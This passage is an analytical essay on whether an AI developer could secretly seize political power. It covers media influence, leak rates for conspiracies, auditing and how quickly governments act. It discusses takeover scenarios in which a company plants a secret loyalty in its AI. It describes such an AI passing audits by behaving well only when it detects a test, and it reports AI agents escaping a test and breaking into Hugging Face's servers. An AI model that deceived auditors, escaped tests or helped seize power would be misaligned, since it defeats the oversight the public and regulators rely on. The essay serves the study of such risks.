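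Owners don't always determine the slant of their outlets. Martin and Yurukoglu note that earlier research on American newspapers found that the owner's politics made little difference and that papers mostly gave readers what they wanted. A newspaper has to do this to make a profit, so an owner who is willing to lose money has more freedom.

### From a few points to a government

In a two-party democracy with plenty of news sources, the arrival of a partisan channel usually shifts the vote by a point or two, and perhaps by several more once the channel has become popular. That can change who wins a close election, but it is far smaller than the landslides in Tegmark's story. If News Corp had an independent 9% chance of swinging each presidential election, it would have a 61% chance of swinging at least one of the ten held over 40 years, but it would not change the outcome of most of them.

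Larger effects seem possible where a channel has little competition, but NTV is only one example, and it gained its influence by offering Russians an alternative to the government. A company trying to dominate the news would be in the government's position, with other outlets offering the alternative. It would first have to buy or bankrupt them, as the Omega Team does.

A media owner can also help a party win without gaining control of it. Fox News won votes for Republicans, but Murdoch couldn't remove a Republican president who ignored him. Berlusconi solved this problem by running for office himself. His channels had about half of Italy's television audience, but his coalition still lost two of the five general elections between 1994 and 2008. His success also depended on the collapse of the governing parties in a corruption scandal that he hadn't caused.

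Berlusconi may have gained more from politicians than from his viewers. In October 1984, prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that his transmitters be disconnected because his network broke a Constitutional Court ruling. The prime minister, Bettino Craxi, his political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that kept the channels on the air. A 1990 law then largely confirmed the arrangement and made it hard for new competitors to get licences. All this happened before Berlusconi had a party or a news programme. The studies of voters would not detect this kind of influence. It resembles the newer scenarios, in which the company needs a few well-placed officials more than it needs the public.

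The natural experiments may miss other effects. A comparison between towns can't detect a change that reaches every town, such as a politician dropping a policy for fear of a hostile channel or a rival network copying the channel's style. Because of such effects, an owner could be more powerful than the vote figures suggest. Governments can also respond to a hostile channel, and their response can matter more than the votes. NTV reduced the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points in December 1999, but the government's candidate, Vladimir Putin, won the presidency three months later. In April 2001, the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel.

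## Would it stay secret, and who could stop it? The record of leaks, audits and government action

NTV criticised the Russian government openly, so the government knew whom to move against. A company that hid its plan might avoid that attention, but only as long as everyone who knew about it kept quiet.

Suppose each of those people has the same chance, p, of leaking the plan in any year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. If N people have to keep the secret for t years, the chance of at least one leak is:

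1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance that at least one of 50 people leaks within five years is about 92%. The company could cut that to about 22% by finding people who are a tenth as likely to leak, or by telling only five people. The second is much easier, so a careful company would start by limiting how many people have to know.

### How often people leak

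Nobody knows the real value of p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. For each case, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and worked out the p that would give the secret an even chance of lasting as long as it did.

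His estimates range from about 0.0004% to 0.025% a year. The table applies the formula above to a secret that must last five years.

| Yearly chance per person | 5 people | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest) | 0.6% | 6% | 46% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

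Grimes's own formula gives almost the same results for small groups but odd results for very large ones. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even a billion conspirators would have a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year.

The original paper also implied that the chance of a secret having leaked could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. A reader pointed out the error three days after publication in the comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), and Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction*. The estimates of p didn't change, because they assume a group of constant size.

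The headcounts are a bigger problem. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM. For the FBI scandal, Grimes counted 500 people, although only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at its centre. If only those 28 could have talked, p, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, rises to about 0.44%, and a group of 50 has a 67% chance of a leak within five years.

Studying only exposed secrets makes p too high, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Grimes acknowledged this and argued that his generous headcounts, which lower p, more than made up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

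Hagen's other objections affect the takeover scenarios more directly. Whitehurst, Snowden and Buxtun came across other people's misconduct at work, so a company has to count everyone who could discover its plan as well as those who are in on it. In Kastner's scenario, only the chief executive plans the takeover. If his chance of giving himself away is 0.1% a year, it is about 0.15% over 18 months. But if 200 engineers could also discover the AI's secret loyalty and each had the same chance of reporting it, the total chance of exposure would be 26%.

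Disclosing wrongdoing doesn't always cause a public scandal, either. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal broke. Some plans also need secrecy for only a short time. Kastner's chief executive needs it for a year or two, whereas the Omega Team has to conceal its ownership of the news through several elections.

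### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, yet most Americans first heard of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Most of the workers didn't know what they were helping to make, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites an official history that counts more than 1,500 cases of people passing on secret information about the Manhattan Project, mostly through careless talk. In 1943, several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

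The worst press leak of the Manhattan Project came in March 1944, when a columnist for the Cleveland Press returned from his holiday and described a guarded city at Los Alamos run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the column, which also includes a rumour about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, but the man was in his sixties. The censors kept Time magazine from following up the story.

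More than a thousand leaks failed to expose the project, whereas Grimes assumes that one is enough. Wellerstein thinks luck was a big reason the project stayed secret. An enemy could have worked out much of the truth from what was already available.

*Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy, describes how security officers kept the atomic bomb project secret from Germany and Japan while Soviet spies sent home details of the bomb's design. Soviet intelligence had heard about British and American plans in September 1941, almost a year before the project formally began. After noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin to warn him.

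Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other, which is close to the independence the formula assumes. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes officials' mistaken belief in 1944 that they had prevented any substantial leak to foreign spies. The public learned of a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

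The columnist guessed that Los Alamos had 5,000 to 6,000 residents. Four spies among that many people over about two and a half years gives a rate of very roughly 0.03% per person per year, close to Grimes's highest estimate. Some spies may still be unknown, so the true rate could be higher.

The spying brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. For an AI developer whose lead is only a few months, a similar leak to a rival could ruin its plan even if the public never heard about it. A developer would also lack wartime censors and staff who keep quiet to help their country win a war. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction, and an employee who discovered a plan to take over the country would have at least as strong a motive to tell someone.

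### The man who bought Peru's television

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police in the 1990s, came closer than almost anyone to controlling the news as the Omega Team does. He secretly paid the country's main television channels to support President Alberto Fujimori. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) studied the signed contracts, receipts and videotapes he kept.

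He spent more than $3 million a month on television, about ten times what he spent on opposition politicians and twelve times what he spent on judges. McMillan and Zoido give two explanations. First, he needed only some of the politicians, and bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, but he needed every popular channel because a single critical one could do him serious harm. Each owner could therefore demand a high price. Second, television matters more because people rarely protest alone. They have to know about an abuse and know that others know, and a broadcast achieves both.

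Anthropic takes in about as much in half an hour as Montesinos spent on all these bribes in a month. Buying the media of a large, rich country would cost far more, but the example suggests that money wouldn't be the main obstacle.

Over 1,400 people later faced criminal charges for their part in the network. Even if each person had only a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, a group of that size would have a 98% chance of a leak within three years. Information did get out in 1997, when Channel 2 reported that the secret police had tortured some of its own agents and that Montesinos's income was far above his salary. The government took away the Peruvian citizenship of the channel's owner, so he could no longer legally own a channel, and a friendly judge handed Channel 2 to other shareholders. Montesinos survived the reports, though the treatment of the owner led to protests in Lima and a critical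 resolution in the US House of Representatives.

Montesinos fell once there was proof of his bribery. In September 2000, an opposition congressman showed reporters a stolen tape of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the channels he paid to play it down. But Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, had never taken his money and showed the tape over and over. The other channels soon broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

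Montesinos had made the tapes to keep his accomplices loyal, since the tapes proved that everyone was guilty. A chief executive who relied on AI instead of accomplices wouldn't need such recordings, although training data and computer logs might still expose him.

He would also face far more outlets like Channel N, because anyone can now post a video. Video is weaker proof than it was in 2000, though. Hardly anyone believed the bribed congressman when he claimed that the cash was a personal loan, but today he could say that an AI had made the tape.

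### Leaks and dismissals at AI developers

AI developers have lost valuable secrets. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers over the course of a year.

Another case gives a rough leak rate for the industry. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023. The company told its staff at a meeting that April but said nothing publicly, and The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. If about 450 people knew for 15 months, Grimes's method gives each person a yearly chance of leaking of about 0.12%, five times his highest estimate. At that rate, a secret shared by 50 people would have a 26% chance of leaking within five years. This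 is only one case, and people might be more willing, or more afraid, to report a planned takeover than an embarrassing hack.

Companies can also use money to keep people silent. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he thought he would lose about 85% of his family's wealth. The threat had evidently worked on others before OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition.

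The most recent dispute involves an outside evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and did not specify the information involved.

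The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

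Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Honest companies also need confidentiality rules, and OpenAI has real secrets to protect, but a company with something to hide could use the same rules to punish anyone who spoke frankly to an auditor. According to the letter, the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the dispute may have made another leak less likely, even though it reached the newspapers within days.

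The law protects some whistleblowers. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk mainly as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who found that the company was biasing its chatbot to win an election might not be protected. American securities law is more promising for an employee who can prove that the company deceived its investors, because it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties.

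### What outsiders can see

A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as roughly 800,000 American homes. It needs permits, as well as power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to estimate the computing power of the largest sites. The Omega Team could hide its ownership of its data centres, but probably not their existence.

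Outsiders can't see what the computers are doing, though. A data centre training a secretly loyal AI looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions.

Payments also leave records. If a film site takes in $100 million a day, banks, card companies and tax offices all see the money. The site's real owner is easier to hide, and in 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to tell it who their owners were. But leaks from the law firms that set up shell companies can still reveal owners. The Panama Papers of 2016, 11.5 million documents from one such firm, exposed the people behind many of the more than 200,000 offshore companies it handled.

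The same case also shows that large groups don't always leak. More than 370 journalists worked on the documents for about a year before they published. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the story in a year, the chance of it staying secret that long would have been only about 2%.

### AI that never leaves the company

Customers notice when a public chatbot behaves strangely, as they did within hours with Grok, but nobody outside the company can see this happen if the AI is used only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system, so governments and the public know very little about what companies run in-house. Internal versions may also be set up differently from public ones, have more access to the company's own systems and do higher-stakes work.

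*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two dangers from this. A badly behaved AI could corrupt the research that produces its successors, or a company could use its internal AI to gather power without anyone noticing. The second closely resembles Kastner's scenario. Competition may make it worse, because companies might release fewer of their best systems to keep an advantage over rivals.

However, a company that suddenly stopped releasing its best models would attract attention, just as the missing physics papers alerted Flerov. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also examined more than 20 legal texts and found language that could already cover internal use under some interpretations. A government might be able to act without a new law, but it would first have to know what to look for.

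### Audits and the White House Accord

Outside auditors are the most direct way to find out whether a developer is secretly trying to take control. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary.

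On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and that there are January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law.

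It is too early to tell how much the auditors will be able to see. If the companies choose and pay them, they will face the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the energy company in the year before the fraud came out.

Even an independent auditor can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars passed for years. A small team from West Virginia University then drove some of them on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit.

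An AI with a secret loyalty could pass an audit the way Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests, by behaving well whenever it detected signs of a test. The Volkswagen case suggests testing the AI during ordinary work. For an AI used inside the company, that means letting auditors watch how the company uses it. Companies may resist this for fear of helping their competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment.

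### How fast governments act

Once a government decides that a company is dangerous, it can sue under competition law, force the owner to sell, freeze the company's money or take over the company. Some of these methods are much faster than others.

| Case | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, United States | Competition lawsuit in 1974, break-up in 1984 | Over 9 years |
| Google Search, United States | Competition lawsuit in 2020; in 2025 the judge limited its conduct but refused to make it sell its browser | Almost 5 years |
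| TikTok, United States | Law requiring a sale in April 2024, new American owners in January 2026 | 21 months |
| Ant Group, China | Regulators halted its share sale after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech | 10 days |
| Russia's central bank | Western governments froze about $300 billion after the invasion of Ukraine | 4 days |

Governments acted within days when they declared an emergency or didn't have to persuade a judge, but court cases took years. Kastner's chief executive could probably take control before a competition case reached trial. The Omega Team needs several years, so it would be more exposed. American emergency powers to freeze assets apply mainly to foreign threats, so they would be harder to use against a domestic company.

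The TikTok law is the closest precedent for the media plan. Congress passed it partly out of fear that China could use the app to manipulate Americans, though there was no public proof that China had done so on a large scale. A government can therefore act against a media owner because of what the owner might do. Trump then postponed enforcing the law for a year, and the eventual buyers included Larry Ellison's Oracle. The sale moved a huge audience to other powerful owners and did little to spread that power more widely.

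Rivals can also hire away staff who know about a plan, publish what they find or sue. But a lawsuit can uncover a plan too late to stop it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public the emails in which its founders had worried about a dictatorship, when some of them were already about seven years old.

### When the government wants the company to succeed

All these measures depend on the government wanting to use them. Paul Christiano expected a dominant company to have its assets confiscated, but that is less likely if the government relies on the company for military technology, tax revenue or an advantage over China. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation may be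 a sensible way to get safety measures quickly, but it also gives the companies regular access to the officials who would have to stop them.

Berlusconi's channels stayed on the air in 1984 because the prime minister overruled the prosecutors. In Kastner's scenario, officials dismiss rival executives' suspicions as envy. In both cases the people with the authority to intervene had already heard the complaints, so another leak might have changed nothing.

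A leak would achieve even less in the Apex scenario, because for years there is no plan to reveal. The company gains its influence mostly in the open, and each step may be legal. The slower tools, such as competition law and limits on media ownership, are better suited to stopping this gradual rise than to stopping a sudden plot, if a government uses them while it can still manage without the company.
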